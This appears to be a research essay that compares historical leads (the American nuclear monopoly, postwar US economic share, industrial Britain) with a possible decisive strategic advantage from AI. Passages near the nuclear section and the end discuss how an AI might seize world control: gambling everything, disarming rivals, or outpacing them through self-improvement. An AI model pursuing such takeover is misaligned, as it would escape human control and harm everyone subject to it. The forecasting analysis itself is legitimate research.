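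Historians disagree about how much the monopoly mattered. Winston Churchill said in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept Europe from communism and London from bombardment. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace*, argues more carefully that the monopoly allowed the western powers to go ahead with building a West German state that Stalin opposed, because the United States would eventually have won a general war. Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, and that it made the Americans more confident and so readier to promise to defend western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

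Stalin's behavior after the monopoly ended is a partial test of whether it had restrained him. If it had, he should have become bolder soon afterward. In September 1949 the Soviet leadership told North Korea's Kim Il Sung not to attack the South, but in January 1950 Stalin agreed to help him do it. The timing fits, but Holloway attributes the change more to the communist victory in China, which Stalin himself mentioned to Kim. The Soviet arsenal was also still tiny that January, so the military balance had hardly changed.

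The political scientist Matthew Kroenig holds that a larger nuclear arsenal gives a country an advantage in a crisis. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* disputes this, and finds too little support in the historical cases for using superiority to compel opponents or protect allies. The years before 1949 should be the best case for Kroenig's view, since American superiority was total. They suggest that superiority was of some use in defending what the United States already held, but of much less use in changing what the Soviet Union held.

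### Why was there no preventive war?

Some people wanted the United States to use the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued at times in these years for forcing the Soviet Union to accept international control under threat of war. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to strike first. A remark often attributed to him is that if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. He thought that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design and that war was certain once the Soviet Union had its own arsenal.

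Both men were outsiders to the decision, but the idea had some support within the government. In July 1947 a board set up by the Joint Chiefs to study the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States reconsider what counts as aggression, so that it could strike first when necessary to prevent its own destruction. General Curtis LeMay, who would soon take over SAC, welcomed the proposal. Truman reportedly found parts of the board's report disturbing. The board had in mind preemption, a strike against an enemy about to attack, rather than preventive war in von Neumann's sense, though the two are easy to confuse when one side expects the other to attack eventually.

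NSC 68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers submitted in April 1950, gives the government's reasons for rejecting preventive war, which were partly about ability and partly about will. According to the paper, an atomic attack would be a powerful blow, but it probably wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant.

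The doubts about American ability repeat what the Harmon committee had found. They should count for more than the moral objection in judging the monopoly, because the United States would not have dominated the world if it had bombed Moscow and then lost Paris to the Soviet army.

American officials also saw less need for a war than von Neumann did. In November 1948 the National Security Council judged that the Soviet Union wanted eventual domination but wasn't looking for a fight, and that a war would most likely start through miscalculation. Most officials also thought they had time, so they had less reason to hurry than if they had known the monopoly would last only four years. Farquhar reports that planners in 1946 thought a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1948 and might not come until 1956.

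What the United States could do can't be separated completely from what it was willing to do, because its nuclear force was small partly by choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget year, and Truman held them to about half that. He feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union, and he wanted to keep spending down. A government that meant to fight a preventive war would have trained more assembly teams, lengthened runways in England and modified more bombers.

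A determined buildup couldn't have removed every limit. Part of the jump in the stockpile after 1947 came from more efficient bomb designs, which the United States tested in the spring of 1948. Maps of the Soviet interior would also have been hard to get, however much the United States spent. A buildup might have produced the force of 1949 a year or two sooner, but no one seems to have worked this out in detail, and the officers who would have used even the 1949 force thought it wasn't enough.

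### How the monopoly ended

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were the three countries that decided to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Soviet effort was small until August 1945. Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, and two weeks later he signed a decree that set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, head of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry. From then on, the project had priority for scarce resources in a country that the war had devastated.

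Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, passed detailed information to Soviet intelligence. So did the young physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Estimates of the time saved by espionage are usually a year or two.

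The design was only part of the problem, though. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium on an industrial scale, and the first test came twenty months after the government's original deadline. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951. It was very unlikely to be permanent, because the use of the bomb in 1945 had already shown that it worked, which was the most valuable fact about it.

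Even Britain, a close ally, was unwilling to leave nuclear weapons to the United States. It had joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, but a 1946 American law shut it out of most further cooperation. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The United States did not stop it, even though Britain depended on American money and protection.

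The Soviet test ended the monopoly but barely changed the balance of forces. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second bomb only on November 1, 1949, and for its third on December 28. If both became usable weapons, the American share of the world's atomic bombs was still about 99% at the end of the year, down from 100%. The test mattered because it showed that the Soviet Union could now make more bombs. In January 1950, Truman announced a program to build the hydrogen bomb, and that spring NSC 68 warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to mount a surprise nuclear attack on the United States.

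### Was this a decisive strategic advantage?

Writers on AI have argued over whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in these years and failed to use it. In an online discussion, Paul Christiano guessed that it probably had one and could have prevented the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons. He estimated that a country needed about four years to make nuclear weapons and another four for them to clearly overtake conventional explosives. On these estimates, a four-year lead would have been decisive, but a two-year lead probably would not have been. Christiano offered this as a rough impression and asked people who knew the history to correct it.

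Several critics have disputed that the United States could have used its monopoly to assert superiority. One replied that it "did not and could not" do so, because it had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948 and only slow, propeller-driven bombers to carry them. Another pointed out that the bombs couldn't stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe, that the Soviet nuclear program was spread over secret sites the United States couldn't have targeted, and that using every bomb at once would have left the United States disarmed. He thought a decisive advantage required a lead of about ten years, and added that the Americans couldn't have planned around their lead because they didn't know how long it would last.

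A defender of Christiano's view answered that the small arsenal proves little, since the government built it without intending to conquer anyone. In the defender's view, the United States would have had more bombs and better ways to deliver them if wartime production had continued. The defender also thought the United States could have won without destroying the Soviet Union, because a dozen working bombs on the capital and the main centers of war production would have been enough to make it surrender.

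The first half of this reply is fair, and it is the best argument on Christiano's side. The second half is hard to reconcile with the Harmon Report. The committee's officers, who had access to the intelligence of the time, assumed that every bomb in an attack on 70 cities would arrive, and they still didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They could have been wrong about Soviet morale, which they admitted was a matter of opinion. But anyone who thinks a dozen bombs would have been enough has to explain what the committee missed.

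A Soviet surrender wouldn't have been enough either. Bostrom's term requires complete world domination, and keeping a monopoly would have meant policing every other country with good physicists. One participant doubted that the United States could have done this, citing Israel. In 1968 the CIA thought Israel might begin a nuclear weapons program within several years, but Israel had probably already built its first bomb. The defender replied that a dominant United States could have sent inspectors anywhere it liked, without much fear of war. That might have worked, but it would have required occupying or supervising much of the world for decades, which takes soldiers, money and cooperative governments as well as bombs.

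On the evidence, the nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage in any year from 1945 to 1949. It is less certain whether an all-out effort from 1945 could have produced one. Judging by the war plans, the United States might have won a long war against the Soviet Union, with enormous losses, but it would still have had to establish its rule over the world afterwards.

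According to Dialogue Review, drawing on a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks the United States had two routes to a singleton in the late 1940s. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened or carried out a first strike, or it could have used its position to found a world government with a nuclear monopoly. He concludes that several of the considerations that held the United States back might not restrain a superintelligent AI.

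An AI with a similar advantage might be less restrained than the United States was. Governments rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept such a bet if its goals favored it. Leaders who try to seize power have to worry that their own supporters will split or turn on them, and a single AI system might not have that problem. A first strike in the 1940s would also have killed millions of people, whereas an AI with sufficiently advanced technology might disarm every rival without killing anyone, which would remove much of the moral and political objection.

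These are all reasons an actor that could take over might choose not to. Bostrom may well be right about them, and they bear on how an AI, or a government with a powerful AI, would behave once it had the means. But they don't show that the United States had the means in 1949. If its main obstacles were too few bombs, short runways and a Soviet army that could reach the English Channel, a bolder or more united government would have faced them too.

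Those obstacles might be smaller for AI. The critic who stressed the slow bombers also noted that the United States invented the bomb in 1945 but couldn't mass-produce it until about 1950, while a developer can copy finished software almost at once. A rival wouldn't have those years to catch up. This slightly overstates software's advantage, because each running copy of an AI system needs compute, and chips and power stations take time to build. But a developer that already had the compute could go from one working system to a great many in far less time than the four years the United States took to go from 2 bombs to 170.

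## How much of the world economy did the United States hold after 1945?

After the Second World War the United States had by far the largest economy in the world. According to the best-known estimates, it produced about 27% of world output in 1950. Writers often say it produced half, but that figure is closer to its share of manufacturing, or to the share of the world's wealth that an American diplomat said it had in 1948.

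### Where "half the world" comes from

The diplomat George Kennan, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, wrote in its February 1948 *Review of Current Trends U.S. Foreign Policy* that the United States had "about 50% of the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population". He gave no source for the 50% and didn't define wealth. Wealth usually means what a country has built up over many years, such as land, houses, machines and gold, whereas output is what it produces in one year. The war had wrecked cities and factories across Europe and East Asia but not in America, and Britain had sold many of its foreign investments to pay for the war. So the United States probably held a larger share of the world's wealth than of its output. But nobody had measured the world's wealth in 1948, so the 50% was at best an informed guess.

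This passage comes from a section on the Far East in which Kennan argued that the United States was "greatly over-extended" in what it thought it could accomplish there. Critics of American foreign policy sometimes quote the passage as a plan for domination, and Kennan did want to preserve the gap in wealth and have officials stop talking about human rights and democracy in Asia. But he didn't think the United States could decide what happened there, even with a 50% share. He expected many Asian peoples to come under Moscow's influence for a time, and thought preventing this would take far more effort than Americans would accept.

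### Manufacturing, output and prices

The United States already made 23.6% of the world's manufactured goods in 1900, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated the American share at about 39% in 1928 and 45% in 1953. Much of the American lead in industry therefore predates World War II.

A share of manufacturing leaves out farming and services. In 1950 most people in Asia and Africa worked on the land, and their crops count toward world output but not toward manufacturing. This is the main reason the American share of all output was so much lower than its share of manufacturing.

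The 27% comes from Angus Maddison, an economist who spent decades estimating countries' past output. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), he worked backward from 2001 using each country's growth rates, and used 1990 price levels to compare countries. He acknowledged that relative prices had changed a great deal over the long term and wanted more checks on the method.

Maddison compared countries at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values goods at similar prices wherever people buy them. The alternative is to convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. If a haircut costs $2 in one country and $10 in another, market rates count five haircuts in the first country as equal to one in the second, while PPP counts them as five. Market rates therefore make rich countries look larger. In 2021, North America's share of world output was nearly ten percentage points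 higher at market rates than at PPP, according to the World Bank's *Size of economies*.

Some of the higher estimates for the postwar years probably come from converting currencies at market rates instead of PPP. The World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, puts the American share at 35–40% around 1950, as reported in The Pioneer's *India to surpass China in share of global GDP by 2060* (2026). The newspaper doesn't give the conversion method, but the range fits market rates better than PPP. World Bank figures cited by GZERO Media (2017) still put the share at 36.4% in 1970, whereas Maddison's estimate for 1973 is about 22%.

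The American share also depends on the year chosen. Maddison's first postwar total for the world is for 1950, when Europe had been recovering for five years. A reader's calculation in The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) puts American output at 42% of Europe's in 1937 and 68% in 1950. The ratio was presumably higher in 1945, when the American share of world output might have been close to half at market exchange rates. But any figure for 1945 depends on guesses about how much the countries ruined by the war were producing.

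### Which share to compare with AI

Each of these estimates is useful for a different comparison:

| American share | Estimate | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth (Kennan, 1948) | about 50% | Ownership of accumulated assets, such as data centers, though the number is a guess |
| Manufacturing (Bairoch, 1953) | about 45% | Control of one strategic industry, such as advanced chips |
| Output, probably at market rates (World Inequality Lab, around 1950) | 35–40% | What a leader can buy from other countries |
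| Output at PPP (Maddison, 1950) | about 27% | How much a leader produces in total |

The last row is the right comparison for forecasts that AI could bring one country more than half of world output. That share would be much larger than the one the United States held after 1945. With 27% of world output, the United States produced only about 37% as much as all other countries combined, whereas a country with 50% would produce as much as the rest of the world.

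Economists disagree about which currency conversion to use when comparing countries' power. Paul Krugman argues for PPP, which makes China's economy the world's largest. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, prefers market rates, because if China and the United States competed to put a naval base on a Pacific island, the current exchange rate would determine how much each could offer. That seems right for anything a government has to buy abroad. PPP is better for what it buys at home, such as soldiers' labor or construction work. Measuring a country's capacity for an AI project requires both, since a country without its own advanced chip industry has to import chips at world prices but can hire local workers to build its data centers.

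### What the position bought

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on postwar monetary rules. They founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members would fix their currencies against the dollar, and the United States would exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The British economist John Maynard Keynes had proposed an international currency and wanted countries with persistent trade surpluses to share the burden of correcting imbalances. The United States expected to run surpluses and preferred its own plan, which the conference largely adopted. The United States also had the most votes in both institutions. Because other governments held dollars as reserves, it could later pay for imports and overseas bases partly in its own currency.

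This leverage allowed the United States to get the policy it wanted from Britain, which needed money, but not to make that policy work. In 1946 it lent Britain $3.75 billion on condition that, from July 1947, Britain let holders of pounds earned in current trade exchange them for dollars. Britain did so for about five weeks, then had to stop because it was running out of dollars.

The Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild western Europe, provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. The plan seems to have had an effect before any money arrived. In November 1947 the Policy Planning Staff's *Résumé of World Situation* listed the prospect of American aid among the reasons the communists' political advance in western Europe had at least temporarily stopped.

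But Kennan doubted that his government could use the aid to apply pressure, because Congress wanted a separate agency to run the program as a technical business operation, which would leave the State Department little say in it. The president also could not spend American output at will, and Kennan warned that delays or cuts in Congress could undo much of the program's effect. He still expected the money and goods to help western Europeans preserve their independence.

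The United States also gained allies. Most of the European countries that founded the North Atlantic alliance in 1949 received Marshall aid. In the Pacific, Kennan guessed that effective control of Japan and the Philippines would be enough to prevent any serious threat from the East. Both countries signed security treaties with the United States in 1951.

### What it could not buy

The Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods but never joined the IMF. In 1946 American officials tried to link a proposed $1 billion loan to economic questions in eastern Europe, but the talks produced no agreement. Stalin rejected Marshall aid in 1947 and pressed Poland and Czechoslovakia to reject it too. The success of American aid may have made Soviet policy harsher. The Policy Planning Staff thought that the halt of the communist advance in western Europe was forcing Moscow to consolidate its hold on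 the East, and expected a complete clampdown. Communists took over Czechoslovakia three months later.

The United States gave China's Nationalist government about $2 billion in grants and credits after Japan's surrender, but the communists still won the civil war in 1949. Kennan had already seen little hope there, and in a February 1948 paper he recommended getting out of America's "unsound commitments" in China as quickly as possible. The Policy Planning Staff also considered it "risky and profitless" to send American troops against communist movements inside other countries.

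The Korean War was a partial success for the United States. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American-led forces drove them back almost to the Chinese border. China then entered the war, which ended in 1953 with the front line close to the original border. South Korea survived, but the United States could not defeat China, whose economy, on Maddison's estimates, was about a sixth the size of the American one. The United States might have done better by attacking China directly, but its leaders feared a wider war.

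American wealth gave the United States the most influence over governments that wanted what that wealth could buy. Britain and France needed dollars badly enough to accept conditions, while Stalin and Mao were prepared to do without them. An AI leader might similarly have a great deal of influence over countries that depend on its systems and much less over a rival that would rather build its own.

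### The share today

The United States is still the largest economy at market rates, but China has overtaken it at PPP:

| | Market exchange rates, 2026 (forecast) | PPP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 14.6% |
| China | 16.8% | 19.6% |

The PPP shares come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The market-rate shares are based on the IMF's October forecasts, as given in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which put American output at $32.64 trillion and China's at $21.55 trillion. The American economy is about 50% larger than China's at market rates but a quarter smaller at PPP.

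The two American shares differ because they use different world totals. EconDash, which republishes IMF data, lists American output at $30.9 trillion for 2025. The IMF puts world output that year at $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP. The PPP total is higher because it gives more weight to output in poorer countries.

The trend also depends on the method. At market exchange rates, the American share fell from 36.4% in 1970 to 24.6% in 2016 and has risen slightly since. At PPP, it has kept falling, from about a fifth in 1992 to 14.6% in 2025, according to *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers (EAC-PM).

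### Did the United States choose to be overtaken?

The United States helped other countries recover, and some of them became its competitors. In his 1948 paper, Kennan wanted to keep the gap in wealth with Asia, but he also recommended making Japan an important economic force again and integrating Germany's economy with the rest of Europe's. He did so for security reasons, fearing that the Soviet Union would dominate an unorganized western Europe. The United States also opened its own market to foreign goods and tolerated European restrictions on American goods.

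The United States could have done less to help Europe recover. In 1945 some American officials wanted to keep Germany's industry permanently small, and Congress could have refused to pay for the Marshall Plan. Recovery would probably have been slower, but it would still have happened. The aid amounted to only a few percent of the recipients' combined output, much of western Europe's industry outside Germany had regained its prewar level by 1948, and the Soviet Union rebuilt without Marshall aid.

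Europe's recovery explains less of the decline in the American share than Asia's growth does. In the calculation posted at The Dupuy Institute, American output was 68% of Europe's in 1950 and 63% in 1990. China and India together had 27.8% of world output at PPP in 2025, slightly more than the United States had in 1950. American consumers bought many of China's exports, but the United States had earlier banned trade with China for two decades, and China's rapid growth followed its own reforms in the late 1970s.

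A simple calculation separates population from income. A country's share of world output equals its share of the world's population multiplied by its income per head relative to the world average:

| | Share of population | Income per head relative to world average | Share of output at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 6% | about 4.5 | about 27% |
| 2025 | 4.3% | 3.4 | 14.6% |

The United States would still have about 19% of world output if only its population share had changed, and about 20% if only its relative income had changed. So roughly half of the decline happened because the rest of the world's population grew faster, which American economic policy could hardly have prevented. This split is approximate because the figures for the two years are based on different price comparisons. UCLA NAID Center's *Methodology for NAID AI Agent* describes a similar problem with joining two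 versions of Maddison's data.

American policy could have affected the other half of the decline, the fall in relative income. Washington might have slowed its competitors by withholding aid, closing its market and keeping Germany and Japan poor. On this evidence, the United States chose at most part of its relative decline, and that choice was reasonable. American output has grown roughly tenfold since 1950, so the country became much richer while its share fell. Some of the countries it helped also became lasting allies. The Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, Canada and four European countries) had 28.3% of world output at PPP in 2025, about what the United States had by itself in 1950. Washington can't direct all of that output as its own, but it would have had fewer rich allies if it had tried to keep them poor.

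## How far ahead was industrial Britain?

Britain was the first country to industrialize, but even at its peak it produced only about 9% of the world's output, a third of the American share in 1950. Its lead was much larger in the new industries. Around 1860 it had about 2% of the world's people and produced roughly half of the world's coal and iron.

### Britain's share of the world total

By Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing, most of which Macmillan reprints, Britain made about 2% of the world's goods in 1750 and 23% in 1880:

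| Share of world manufacturing | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 32.8% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 29.8% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 13.2% | 23.6% | 6.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 14.8% | 32.0% | 3.6% |

Records for the early years are thin, especially in China and India, where people made most goods by hand at home or in small workshops. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* puts Britain's share for 1870 much higher, at 31.8%. Those tables leave only 11% for India, China and every country they don't list, so they probably miss much of Asia's handmade output. For 1913, both sets of estimates put Britain's share at about 14%.

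Britain's share of total world output was smaller. The figures in Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* work out at 1.1% in 1500, 1.8% in 1600, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820, 9.1% in 1870 and 8.3% in 1913. Forethought uses the eightfold rise between 1500 and 1870 in its forecast for AI. Even in 1870, China's economy (17%) and India's (12%) were larger than Britain's.

Britain's position was different in the new industries. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy reports that around 1860 Britain produced 53% of the world's iron and 50% of its coal, and used just under half of the world's raw cotton. He also quotes an estimate that Britain had 40 to 45% of the world's capacity in modern industry. Steam power is harder to measure. Michael Mulhall, a nineteenth-century statistician, estimated that Britain had a little under 40%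 of the world's steam horsepower in 1840 and about a quarter in 1860. By his figures, the United States had somewhat more in both years, much of it in riverboats and locomotives.

As with the American share after 1945, the right figure depends on the comparison. Britain's half of the world's coal and iron is closest to an AI leader's share of advanced chips or compute, while its 9% of world output is closest to a share of GDP. People who think of Britain as dominant usually have the new industries in mind.

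### War with China

The First Opium War is the usual example of a country using its industrial lead to defeat another. On Maddison's figures, China's economy in 1820 was about six times the size of Britain's.

In 1839 Chinese officials in Canton seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, which British merchants were smuggling in from India. Britain sent warships and troops the next year to demand compensation and better terms of trade. Most of the warships were wooden sailing ships, but the fleet also had armed steamers. One of them, the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing ships against the wind. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and so blocked a main supply route to Beijing. China agreed to terms the following month.

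Under the Treaty of Nanjing, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade, paid 21 million silver dollars and accepted limits on its tariffs. Fewer than a hundred British soldiers and sailors died in combat, though disease killed many more. Chinese losses were in the thousands.

Industry explains only part of this result. Britain had a large, experienced navy before it had steamships, and it drew many of its soldiers and much of its money from India. The victory was also limited. Britain did not try to govern China, and it fought a second war alongside France from 1856 to 1860 to get further concessions.

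Some unindustrialized countries could resist Britain. In January 1842, while Britain was winning in China, Afghan fighters destroyed a British-led column of about 16,000 soldiers and civilians as it retreated from Kabul. Gunboats could not reach Kabul, and steam engines were of little use in a mountain pass in winter.

### Why the lead counted for less in Europe

Britain's industrial advantage over Russia was about as large as its advantage over China. Britain's industrial output per head was about seven times China's in 1840 and about seven times Russia's in 1854, when Britain entered the Crimean War. Both ratios are interpolated between the dates listed in Bairoch's index, which *A History of Western Society* reprints.

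In the Crimean War, Britain fought Russia alongside France, the Ottoman Empire and later Sardinia, and the allies needed almost a year to take the port of Sevastopol. The peace treaty of 1856 barred Russian warships from the Black Sea, but Russia rejected that rule in 1870, and Britain accepted the change the next year.

Russia had little modern industry, but for more than a century it had trained and armed its soldiers as European armies did. Its weapons were often older than the allies', but it had enough of them to inflict heavy losses on an invader. The two wars suggest that an industrial lead matters less once the weaker side has adopted most of the leader's military methods. They can't establish a rule, because they also differed in geography, leadership and aims.

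Britain had even less influence over Prussia. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight more than the Danes. Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark in 1864, and Britain stayed out because France wouldn't join and the British army was too small to fight alone. By 1871 Prussia had united Germany. Britain's industrial lead didn't make up for its small army, although the army's size was partly a choice, since British governments could have raised a larger one.

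Trade followed the same pattern. Britain compelled China to keep its tariffs low, but the United States raised its own in the 1860s and Germany did so in 1879, both partly to protect their industries from British competition. Britain could have stopped them only by going to war.

### Keeping the machines and the workers at home

For more than a century Britain tried to prevent other countries from copying its industries. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. A 1749 law made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. Later laws covered cotton machines, metalworking tools and, in 1799, the recruitment of coal miners. The penalties were heavy. Under an Irish law of 1785, a recruiter of textile workers faced a £500 fine and a year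 in prison, and an exporter of textile tools faced a £200 fine and the loss of the equipment.

Some of these laws were a response to spying by other governments. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government for several decades. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he collected tools, samples and technical details from English industries and persuaded experienced workers to move to France.

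Private recruiters did much the same. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages. Once the workers were in France, contracts, debts and a passport system made it hard for them to leave. Some employers sent some of them back to England to get the latest machines and recruit more workers.

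Americans acquired British textile technology by attracting emigrants through newspapers and by visiting Britain. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the design in England. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom on a visit in 1810–11.

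Customs officers in British ports made emigrants state their trade under oath, but this was easy to get around. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote home that American customs officers had asked how he got out without taking a false oath. He quoted a satirical poem to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat the line so they could write it down.

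Machines were harder to use without the people who understood them. Someone smuggled a spinning mule, an advanced machine for making fine yarn, to Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic Joseph Hague couldn't put it together. In 1824 British engineers and manufacturers still disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay, a leading London toolmaker, thought the French could copy the latest machines from encyclopedia drawings. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought a copyist would need a full-sized machine, not just a model. The engineer William Fairbairn said the French had English machines but had failed to make them work. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated his rivals, because few of them had his precision tools.

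Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843. During those years, a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that a British firm might not be allowed to send there. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concludes from government records that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, even though the officials were ingenious.

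By the 1840s, thousands of British industrial workers had moved to the continent. They included hundreds of lacemakers from the East Midlands, who took a new lacemaking technology to northern France. *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon 2019) explains that moving let them sell to French customers without paying import duties or smugglers. French tariffs on British lace therefore helped bring the technology to France.

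### How quickly others caught up

Copying a machine took a few years or decades, but building an industrial economy took longer. Bairoch's index lets us estimate Britain's lead in years by finding when Britain had reached the level of industry per head that each follower had in a given year. The estimates below assume steady growth between Bairoch's dates and are rounded to the nearest five years.

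| Years behind Britain in industry per head | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| United States | 45 | 40 | 35 | ahead |
| France | 45 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Germany | 70 | 50 | 50 | 35 |

Belgium was the first country on the continent to industrialize. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines there by about 1800, while the British bans were still in force. Germany started later but gained ground faster. France fell further behind by this measure, though it was still getting much richer.

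A country can overtake another in total output before it catches up in output per person. The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and Germany had passed Britain by 1913. Both had larger populations than Britain by then, so they could manufacture more in total without matching its output per person.

Britain therefore led its main rivals by 30 to 70 years in 1860, many times longer than the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, but it did not gain control over them. The lead measured how widely Britain used modern industry, and a rival could defend itself without matching that. Prussia in 1864 had much less industry per head than Britain, but it could make good rifles and artillery.

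It's hard to say how much the bans slowed Britain's followers. They probably delayed some projects, as the useless spinning mule in Philadelphia suggests. But Belgium, France and the United States all had growing textile industries before Parliament repealed the last controls, and war, poor transport and a shortage of cheap coal also slowed the followers.

### Have first movers gained less each time?

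In 2008, Robin Hanson used industrial Britain to argue that an AI takeoff would probably not leave one actor in control. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he compared AI with a few earlier transitions to faster growth, including the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He called this an "outside view", a forecast based on similar past cases instead of the details of the new one. He concluded that the first to adopt each new way of growing gained an advantage, but a smaller one each time.

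Hanson gave three possible reasons for this, one of which is that fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles. In other work, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is 10,000 generations per doubling for hunter-gatherers, 36 for farmers and less than one for industrial societies. If a first mover keeps its advantage for a fixed fraction of a doubling, its descendants now have much less time to replace everyone else.

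Hanson also pointed to better communication. One animal species can't pass its genetic improvements to another, so an improvement spreads mainly when the species that has it displaces its competitors. People can copy ideas from their neighbors, so an idea can spread without one group displacing another.

Hanson's remaining reason was that independent competitors can displace each other more easily than interdependent ones. He thought western Europe as a whole pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution. Britain started it but "did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe", while western Europe gained more against outsiders. He expected small groups to find it harder to pull ahead as larger parts of the world come to depend on each other.

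Maddison's figures allow a rough test of the claim about Britain:

| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's share of western European output | 12.8% | 22.1% | 27.1% | 24.8% |
| Western Europe's share of world output | 22.5% | 23.6% | 33.6% | 33.5% |

From 1700 to 1870, Britain's share of western European output doubled, while western Europe's share of world output rose by only half. Britain therefore gained more against its neighbors than the region did against the rest of the world, which contradicts Hanson's claim. That claim fits 1820 to 1870 better. Some of the earlier gain came from Britain's fast-growing population, and Maddison's figures for 1700 are uncertain.

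Hanson's account of how the transition turned out is better supported. Western Europe and the United States shared in the change, but China did not. In 1860 Britain had more than four times Germany's industrial output per head and 16 times China's. By 1913 it had only 1.4 times Germany's but 38 times China's.

A temporary lead in AI could be enough to gain control if the leader can use it before others catch up. Britain's lead shrank over half a century without giving it control of Europe. Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. An AI leader would have less time than Britain had, but it might be able to do much more with it.

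AI could also weaken two of Hanson's reasons. A developer can copy an AI system in minutes or hours, so many "generations" of AI could fit into a doubling of one month. Hanson acknowledged that this part of his argument depends on how long generations are. A commenter on his post added that farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. This secrecy isn't perfect, since employees leave and spies steal files, but an outsider can't inspect the code by walking through a factory.

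### Does knowledge have to leak?

Yudkowsky returned to the disagreement in 2013. He argued that even if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, the country with the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge other countries had already produced.

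He contrasted this with the split between early humans and chimpanzees. Genetic improvements in one line did not pass to the other, so humans kept pulling ahead. A self-improving AI might be in a similar position. As he had argued in 2008, AI systems with different designs may have little to trade, and developers may keep their work secret. An AI seven days ahead of its nearest rival might then improve enough in that time to prevent the rival from catching up.

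Yudkowsky also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements and their owners earn more by selling an improvement than by keeping it to themselves. Those who fell behind could then catch up cheaply. He still considered a local takeoff more likely, mainly because he expected large returns from an AI using its intelligence to improve itself. But he granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster through sharing, and he took the possibility of a global takeoff more seriously because of Hanson's argument.

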